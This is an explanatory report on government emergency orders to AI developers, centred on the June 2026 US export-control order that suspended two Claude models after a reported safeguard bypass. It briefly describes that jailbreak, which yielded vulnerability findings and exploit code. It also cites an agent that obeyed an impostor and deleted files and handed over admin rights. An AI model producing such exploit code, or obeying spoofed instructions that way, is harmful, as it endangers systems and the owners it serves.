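# Emergency Government Orders to AI Developers: Who May Give Them, and How to Authenticate, Review and Log Them

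## What emergency orders to AI developers can demand

An emergency order is a binding government instruction that takes effect before the usual notice, hearing or court approval. Regulators have long used such orders against physical hazards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of the US aviation authority grounding two Boeing 737 models in 2019. More recently, companies that train and run large AI models have received emergency orders too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

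Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. No American instrument written for AI lets anyone halt a running system, so an official who needs to act quickly has to use a power created for another purpose. In June, that power was export control. The effect of an order then depends a good deal on what the developer controls.

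### The parts of a deployed model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Running the model on a request is called inference. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers only send requests and receive answers. They can use a website, an app, or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. Cloud companies also sell access to some closed models. Anthropic's, for example, are available through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

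Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect a potentially harmful request or answer and block the response. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a classifier that can pause an answer halfway while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. Classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can offer one model as two products with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

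Finally, the developer holds stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company required Fable 5 customers to accept 30 days' retention, partly to study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

### Three kinds of order

A *suspension order* requires the developer to stop offering a model to some or all users. The developer closes accounts, refuses API requests or stops inference altogether, and cloud resellers must cut off access too. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July that had not become law by October, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop inference, end user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down. The bill also includes milder steps, such as slowing inference, disabling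 a single capability, or moving operations that depend on the model to an earlier version.

Suspending a model for some users can be harder than suspending it for all, because the developer must be able to identify which users the order covers. Export law complicates this further through its rule on *deemed exports*, under which a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in an American office has legally exported it to the colleague's home country. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advises business customers to know which of their American staff could keep using a model under such a restriction.

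Suspension also works less well on agents, meaning models connected to tools through which they act. Perez counts six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply, and different firms usually control them. If the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already issued may still run, and emails it has already sent will not be recalled.

An *output restriction* requires the developer to stop a model or service from producing or showing specified content but lets it otherwise keep running. The developer could comply by, for example, adding a classifier or training the model further. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault by measures such as retraining. This duty doesn't depend on an official's order, but an emergency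 order could require the same steps.

The main difficulty is describing the forbidden content precisely. In June, Anthropic trained a classifier against one reported bypass. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An order with a loose description will lead classifiers to flag more harmless requests.

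A *data handover* requires the developer to give the government user records, conversations, technical documents or model weights. The developer can hand over only data it still holds, so its retention period limits what an order can obtain. Requiring the developer to preserve data is a lesser demand than requiring it to hand data over. The bill in the US House of Representatives would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), while the government would use a separate subpoena power to demand documents.

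### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

All of this requires the developer to control the model, and developers of open-weight models give up that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do about misuse: monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, or discontinue the model. The developer can't do any of these for a copy that someone has downloaded.

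A developer cannot recall a published copy of a model's weights, because the copy is a file on somebody else's hardware and runs without contacting the developer. Its holder can train it further for a new purpose, remove the safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer knowing, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise describes the resulting access as permanent. Researchers have tried to make published weights resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the techniques immature, since people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse them. By contrast, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) regards shutting down a system that runs only in data centres as relatively straightforward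 in technical terms.

An emergency order about an open-weight model can still require the developer to close its own hosted service and take down its download page. The government would need a separate order for everyone else who hosts a copy, and Perez found no instrument addressed to the hubs that distribute models. The same applies if a closed model's weights are stolen, or leak from a government office that had demanded a copy.

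### Requests, court orders and ordinary demands

An *informal request* has no stated legal force, and the developer may lawfully refuse it. For example, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners before any wider release. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its position voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This sharp legal contrast may be weaker in practice, since OpenAI received the request about two weeks after a competitor had received a binding order.

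A judge issues a court order, usually after an official or a private party applies for one. *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes an official who asked for an order instead of issuing one. American safety law requires some officials to apply to a court and allows others to issue orders themselves. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must petition a district court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit would be impracticable.

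Ordinary regulatory demands either give a company time to argue or arise from a standing duty it already knows about, such as California's requirement that frontier developers report critical safety incidents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* includes both ordinary and emergency procedures. The Secretary could fine a company only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but a shutdown order would bind the company immediately, and a petition for reconsideration would not pause it.

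### The people involved

The *issuing authority* is the official or body with legal power to give the order. The *duty officer* is whoever is on call at the developer when the order arrives. This person handles the order first and will often have to act before senior lawyers have read it. Cloud resellers control some of the access routes and may hold their own customer records. The *reviewer* is a court or other independent body that judges the order later, with more time and usually more evidence.

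Users have the least say and bear much of the disruption. Hengesbaugh suggests that companies plan for a model suddenly becoming unavailable, perhaps by building redundancy across several models, though this is expensive. Some users are governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied states were already relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems when the June order cut them off.

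### Two errors

A developer can make two kinds of error: obeying a false or unlawful order, or delaying a genuine and urgent one. Most precautions against one make the other more likely.

Perez finds two similar failures with escalator emergency buttons, which people can fail to press when needed or press needlessly. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator's steps for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But stopping an escalator needlessly can also injure riders. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

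A prankster can deceive an AI system remotely. Perez cites an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges. People have been fooled in the same way by forged police requests for user data. A *spoofed order* is any message falsely presented as coming from an issuing authority, whether the sender forged it or used a stolen official account.

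Suppose the duty officer thinks a message is 95% likely to be genuine and lawful, and could settle the matter with a half-hour check. Obeying at once carries a 5% chance of acting wrongly, while checking first carries a 95% chance of delaying a proper order. The check therefore reduces expected harm if wrongful obedience would do more than nineteen times as much damage as the delay. Wrongly shutting down a chatbot for a short time might not do that much damage, but sending a political activist's conversations to an impostor almost certainly would.

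### What a developer can undo

The size of the damage depends heavily on whether the developer can reverse what it did.

| What the developer does | What it can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends a hosted model | Access | Work that users lost in the meantime |
| Tightens a classifier | The earlier setting | Harmless requests refused in the meantime |
| Loosens a safeguard | The safeguard | Harmful output that users obtained, and its effects |
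| Hands over conversations | Nothing in the recipient's hands | Exposure of the people who wrote them |
| Hands over or publishes weights | Nothing in the recipient's hands | Every copy, open to modification |

An output restriction would normally tighten a safeguard, but the table has a row on loosening one because a developer could receive a message ordering it to switch off a classifier for a named account, on the ground that an agency needs the blocked capability. If the developer later learns that the order was spoofed, it can switch the classifier back on but cannot retrieve any attack code already obtained through the account.

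Suspension is the easiest order to reverse, but restoring access does not undo all of its consequences. If a hospital or power company runs part of its operations on the model, suspending the model abruptly could cause harm that outlasts the outage. The bill in the US House of Representatives would make the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting requirements for shutdown capability.

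Delay can also do irreversible harm. An *emergency data request* seeks user data without a warrant or court order because of imminent danger to life or of serious injury. If the danger is real, an hour spent on verification may do more harm than the disclosure. Requiring full verification first is therefore a poor rule for data requests, even though disclosure is permanent, and a fast check is more valuable for them than for any other emergency order.

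### Four questions about one order

People tend to ask whether an order is "valid", which runs together four separate questions. Is the sender who they claim to be? Does the sender have the power to give this order? Are the facts behind it right? Is the measure proportionate to them? Consider an invented order to an invented company:

> To Larkspur AI. Under section 12 of the Product Safety Act, I order you to withdraw your model Heron from all users within one hour and to send this office every conversation held since 1 January. Heron has given users instructions for disabling hospital ventilators. Deputy Commissioner, Office of Product Safety.

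The duty officer makes an *independent-channel check*, calling a number the company obtained beforehand and ignoring any contact details in the message. The deputy commissioner answers and confirms sending the order, so it is authentic.

The order fails on every other point. Section 12 covers the recall of physical goods and gives the office no power over software or user records. The transcript behind the complaint came from another company's model. Even if Heron had produced it, Larkspur could have used a classifier to block answers about ventilators and left the rest of the service running. Investigators would have needed only the few conversations on that subject, not every user's.

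A confirmed phone call establishes only who sent the order, which the duty officer can often do in minutes. The danger is that people will treat the other three questions as settled too. A lawyer needs to assess the legal power behind the order, and checking the facts may require engineers and evidence that the government has not shared. Proportionality is often the hardest to judge under a deadline. In June, Anthropic treated the order as coming from the government and complied with it, but disputed both the facts and the proportionality of the measure.

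A developer ordered to suspend a model can reasonably comply first and dispute the order later, because a court or other independent body that examines the order once it is in force (*after-the-fact review*) can have access restored. Complying first is much worse when the order demands conversations or model weights. If a court finds the order unlawful a month later, it can forbid the government to use what it received, but it cannot make anyone forget the material or be sure that no copy survives. The developer therefore needs an answer on whether the demand is within the government's legal power and proportionate before it hands anything over.

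## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The order came three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released. It was the first time the US government had intervened to limit the release of a leading AI model. Officials used export rules written for goods, software and technical know-how, which let them act within a day. It is unclear whether those rules cover a chatbot, and officials gave several different reasons for using them over the following weeks.

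### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cyber defence programme. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

A source close to Anthropic told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the company had announced the launch date to officials several times and that nobody objected. But Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Anthropic had also damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a Glasswing list of 111 that the administration had approved.

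Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent the same day that the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other companies, were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

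Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

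Some later accounts tie the 90-minute deadline to the letter, including Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* and a law firm's commentary, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The reporting closest to the events places it in the phone call. Axios does so, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who places it in the initial call, and Herrera and Nolan put it before the export controls. The times also fit this version better. Ninety minutes from the call ended at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter. Ninety minutes from the letter would have ended before 7 pm, yet the models stayed up until about 10, and Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately. The deadline was therefore almost certainly given in the call, although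 this account relies on people close to Anthropic, and the officials quoted in these reports don't address it.

As far as anyone has reported, the caller cited no legal power, so the 90-minute demand was only an informal request. The company was not under a binding order until the letter arrived.

A US official later told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction to say that a letter was coming. Amodei called back that night, having realised that both models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government wanted the models down for everyone and used a rule about foreign access to achieve this, so the worldwide shutdown was not an unintended result of Anthropic's inability to check nationality.

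### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what American companies may send abroad. BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, often after inviting comments. It can instead send one company a private *is-informed letter*, which immediately requires that company to have a licence to export a named item.

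BIS has used these letters before, notably to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a letter usually restricts dealings with specific counterparties, the government keeps it private, and a broader public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was the first anyone had seen that covered every foreigner in the world.

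The procedure inside government is also light. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that they don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026).

Formally, the letter imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, quotes the main demand. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* summarises the rest. The company was to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter on the form. The requirement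 would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A green-card holder in Chicago was therefore outside the order, but an American using Fable 5 in Paris was arguably covered, because the letter applied to destinations as well as people. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location as well as their citizenship or residency status. Applying for individual licences was impractical for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

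Under the deemed-export rule, the order also applied inside Anthropic's own offices, where foreign engineers lost the right to work with the models. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because of the effect on American business. Rozenshtein objects that a control on the model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

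### The two provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence from a single company when BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence, directly or by diversion. It covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The statute, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

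A rule about the military intelligence services of certain countries is an odd basis for barring ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The best defence of the wide scope is the possibility of "diversion". An intelligence officer can open an account from a third country under a false name, so a ban limited to users in China and Russia might stop very few of its intended targets. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement that applies regardless of use unprecedented.

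Perhaps Commerce also cited the statute because the regulation is limited to particular countries and the statute is not. But the same section of the Act has its own procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which four members of the House of Representatives read as requiring interagency review and public notice. Kessler has confirmed that no interagency review took place. The statute seems to require a slower process than the regulation, which allows a quick private letter. It isn't obvious that Commerce can combine the regulation's speed with the statute's scope by citing both.

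The measure is also poorly suited to the danger that officials described. If a foreign criminal could get past Fable 5's safeguards, an American one could do so just as easily. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly, it could have complied fully with the letter and still left the weakness open to everyone in the United States.

### Is using a model an export?

Even a proper finding of risk gives Commerce power only over exports. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export: the model's weights, the content it produces, and any use of the running model.

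Export controls fit model weights best, because the weights are the technology itself and giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release under the deemed-export rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled certain weights, though the Trump administration abandoned it. But a control on weights would barely affect the public, who never receive them.

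A more inventive theory is that the models' outputs are the controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Some outputs might meet that definition, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, and giving a user an answer plainly releases it to them. Lutnick, however, put the licence requirement on the two models by name. The letter did not single out any kind of output or, as Mayer Brown observes, identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary. This theory would also justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which is the factual point the two sides disputed.

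For almost everyone affected, the order depends on whether ordinary use counts as an export. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one, because it does not disclose the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to call that use a release. Use from abroad is also hard to call an export, because no part of the model leaves the country.

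BIS's past advice also suggests that existing export controls do not cover remote access. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as not being an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website after the order. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that existing law does not already cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes write a law only to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

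*Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to answer with distillation, in which someone asks a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Commerce would argue that if use lets a rival copy much of what the model can do, then use gives the technology away. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this because it has often complained that Chinese laboratories distill its models. But export law already deals with a similar case. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat one. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it better justifies controlling bulk use than controlling a single question.

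Anthropic might also invoke an exception for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review calls a plausible way out. That seems to conflict with the argument about release, because a company that says its users never receive the model will struggle to argue that it has already disseminated it.

The theory looks sound for weights, arguable for some outputs and weak for ordinary use, which is what the order stopped. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Opinions were harsher once lawyers could read the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", and a customer sued on June 23, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter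 was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot or API at all.

On that last reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running worldwide and only denied foreign staff access to the weights. Trying this on a Friday evening would have been reckless, because the letter included criminal penalties and, by the official's account, the Commerce Secretary said on the phone that the models were meant to go offline. People who receive a vague order backed by heavy penalties will usually follow the broadest reading its words could support.

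Commerce had a more conventional option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Every developer would then know the threshold. Sanctions law is another option, and some existing Treasury sanctions cover cloud services, but Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

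### What the two sides say happened

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Neither side disputes this, but they disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic reacted.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's fullest public account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". In passages New Kerala (2026) quotes, Sacks said he found it hard to see how a bypass allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon" could be anything but serious. The post deserves some caution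 as evidence because Sacks introduced it as what "I believe to be true" after talking to people inside and outside government, which makes it second-hand on the central question of what Amodei said.

One unnamed official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. A commentary in Lawfare also criticized the company, arguing that when officials passed on Jassy's concerns, Anthropic "blew them off."

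Both versions could be honest. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and it didn't, which an official could call a refusal. If Anthropic had heard only that there was a threat, it could also say that it never refused to repair a fault. A written request describing the fault and the fix would have settled who was right.

In its June 30 account of the bypass, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities in tests. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 normally refused because the company had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. But officials told Fox Business that the bypass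 opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, which cover only what Amazon's report contained and don't rule out that someone could have pushed the technique further. Still, outside specialists agreed with the company. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the research showed. Anthropic chose Moussouris, so her review was not neutral, but the government has offered nothing comparable for outsiders to examine. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

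The government has offered assurances that it ran its own tests. A US official told Axios that the government did so once it became apparent that the issue needed attention. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told the House committee. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce that tests AI models. In their reported remarks, neither the official nor Kessler said when the tests took place or what they found. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, so any independent testing before the order must have been quick.

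The dispute reflects a real difference over how to measure risk, which Tech Policy Press explains well. Anthropic measured what Fable 5 added to the tools attackers already had, and by that measure suspending it achieved little. An official can instead ask what the model is able to do, regardless of what else exists, on the ground that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". This second view is strongest for published weights. With a hosted model, the developer can cut off access later, so the damage from waiting a few days for evidence is the harm done in those days plus whatever a rival manages to distil. That damage might be great if the bypass really opened Mythos's full abilities, and very small if Anthropic's tests are right.

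The administration's other explanations made the reason for the order even less clear. In Sacks's view, the order should end once Anthropic patched the fault. Another official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had obtained Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the bypass. Some observers suspected a grudge, since Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Each explanation implies a different end to the order, and not all of these are within Anthropic's control, since a company can patch a classifier in days but can't harden the government's computers.

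### Twelve questions from Congress

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions and is a good inventory of what the order left unstated. Apart from the two provisions cited, Anthropic could not have learned any of the following from it:

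1. The complete legal basis, including every authority besides section 744.22(b).
2. Whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, and if not, why it thought it could skip it.
3. The facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk.
4. The technical evaluations behind the decision, and who took part in them.
5. Whether the worrying capability was unique to these models, and whether Commerce had tested all models, including unrestricted and open-weight ones, against one standard.
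6. When officials first raised concerns with the developer, and through what channel.
7. Whether they asked for a voluntary pause or repair, how long they waited, and whether they gave the developer the facts and a chance to respond.
8. The criteria for rescinding the licence requirement.
9. The criteria and timeline for restoring public access by revising the decision.
10. The criteria and timeline for granting a licence.
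11. Who in the administration decides whether access can return.
12. Whether other developers have received or will receive such letters, and whether a general control would go through public rulemaking.

The members asked for a response by June 26 and offered to hear it in a classified session if necessary. Kessler's testimony, reported on July 17, is the closest thing to a public answer, but it covers only a few of these points. Kessler said that no interagency review was required, citing the usual practice for is-informed letters. As reported, that doesn't address the separate process in the 2018 Act, which the second question was about. On the fourth question, Kessler named CAISI but didn't describe any evaluation. On the last, Kessler expected more rules on model releases and pointed to the president's June 2 executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the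 government new models before release. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days, and the two sides held talks almost daily. The company argued that it had already fixed the problem. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA found its first changes insufficient and asked for more, and that the heads of several agencies gradually gave their approval.

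Lutnick lifted part of the order on June 26, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". The rest of the order would "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

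Fable 5 got no relief, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, because they could vet a hundred institutions but not the public. Oddly, as the letter was worded, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could again work with Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards.

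On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its current and future models;
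- to tell the government about malicious activity.

By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the reported bypass. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness without making the model less useful to defenders. This was half right, since the classifier works but raises more false alarms. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the researchers were also praising the safeguards that had led to the order. But the public knows of this assessment through Anthropic, and it is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first repairs, unless the researchers meant that the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this one technique.

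Anthropic describes its promises in more detail than Lutnick does. It says it will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and have its staff work alongside the evaluators. It will also share significant bypasses and its defences against them, set aside computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continues earlier cooperation, but the order concerned two models, and Anthropic left the negotiation with obligations covering models it has not yet built.

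Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale could prevent another dispute like June's. But the first criterion reflects Anthropic's position in that dispute, and an official who judges a model by what it can do, regardless of what else is available, has no reason to accept it.

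Commerce kept the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition lets Commerce act even if Anthropic keeps its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. An outsider therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had broken them.

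Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. It no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

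## Deciding who may order a model suspended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single afternoon because he had the power to act without anyone else's agreement. Legislators drafting a law specifically for suspending models could likewise give the power to one department head, or they could give it to a specialist agency, an independent regulator, a court, or several officials who must agree. The choice affects how quickly an order can be issued, how well whoever issues it understands the model, who can put pressure on them, and who answers for a mistake.

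### Five possible issuers

A minister or department head can usually order a suspension fastest. Ministers can read classified intelligence, telephone a chief executive and sign an order the same day, and a legislature can question them about it afterwards. But few of them know much about AI models, so they depend on their staff and on whoever manages to reach them. They are also the most exposed to political pressure, because a president or prime minister can dismiss them and the company receiving the order may be a government contractor, a donor or a public critic.

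A specialist agency should understand the evidence better. The two obvious candidates in the United States are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, and CAISI, the model-testing centre in the Department of Commerce. Both sit inside departments, though, so a Secretary can overrule their heads. An agency also loses expertise when its staff leave. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as short of resources and talent and notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

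Members of an independent regulator serve fixed terms, and a government can't easily remove them over an unwelcome decision, but neither can voters. Most existing regulators specialise in something other than AI, such as data protection or competition, and will tend to see a model's dangers in terms of their own field.

Courts are the best protected from pressure, and they can be quick. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally expires within 14 days. The larger obstacle is that a judge needs a law to apply, and a developer can offer a dangerous model without breaking any. A judge who has heard only the government's evidence would also have difficulty judging how dangerous the model is.

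Requiring several officials to agree makes a rash or vindictive order less likely, but reaching them all takes time. The requirement protects less when they all work for the same president. It makes more sense to require several signatures for suspending a model than for lifting the suspension, at least when the government could suspend the model again within hours. The June order did the opposite, since Commerce could impose the controls alone but, by one official's account, several agency heads had to be satisfied before it lifted them.

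The best arrangement is probably for a minister or agency head to give an order that lasts a few days and continues only if someone the government can't dismiss confirms it. Neither of the bills in the US House of Representatives works like this, although Italy's data protection authority does something similar internally.

### What Italy, the European Union and Australia chose

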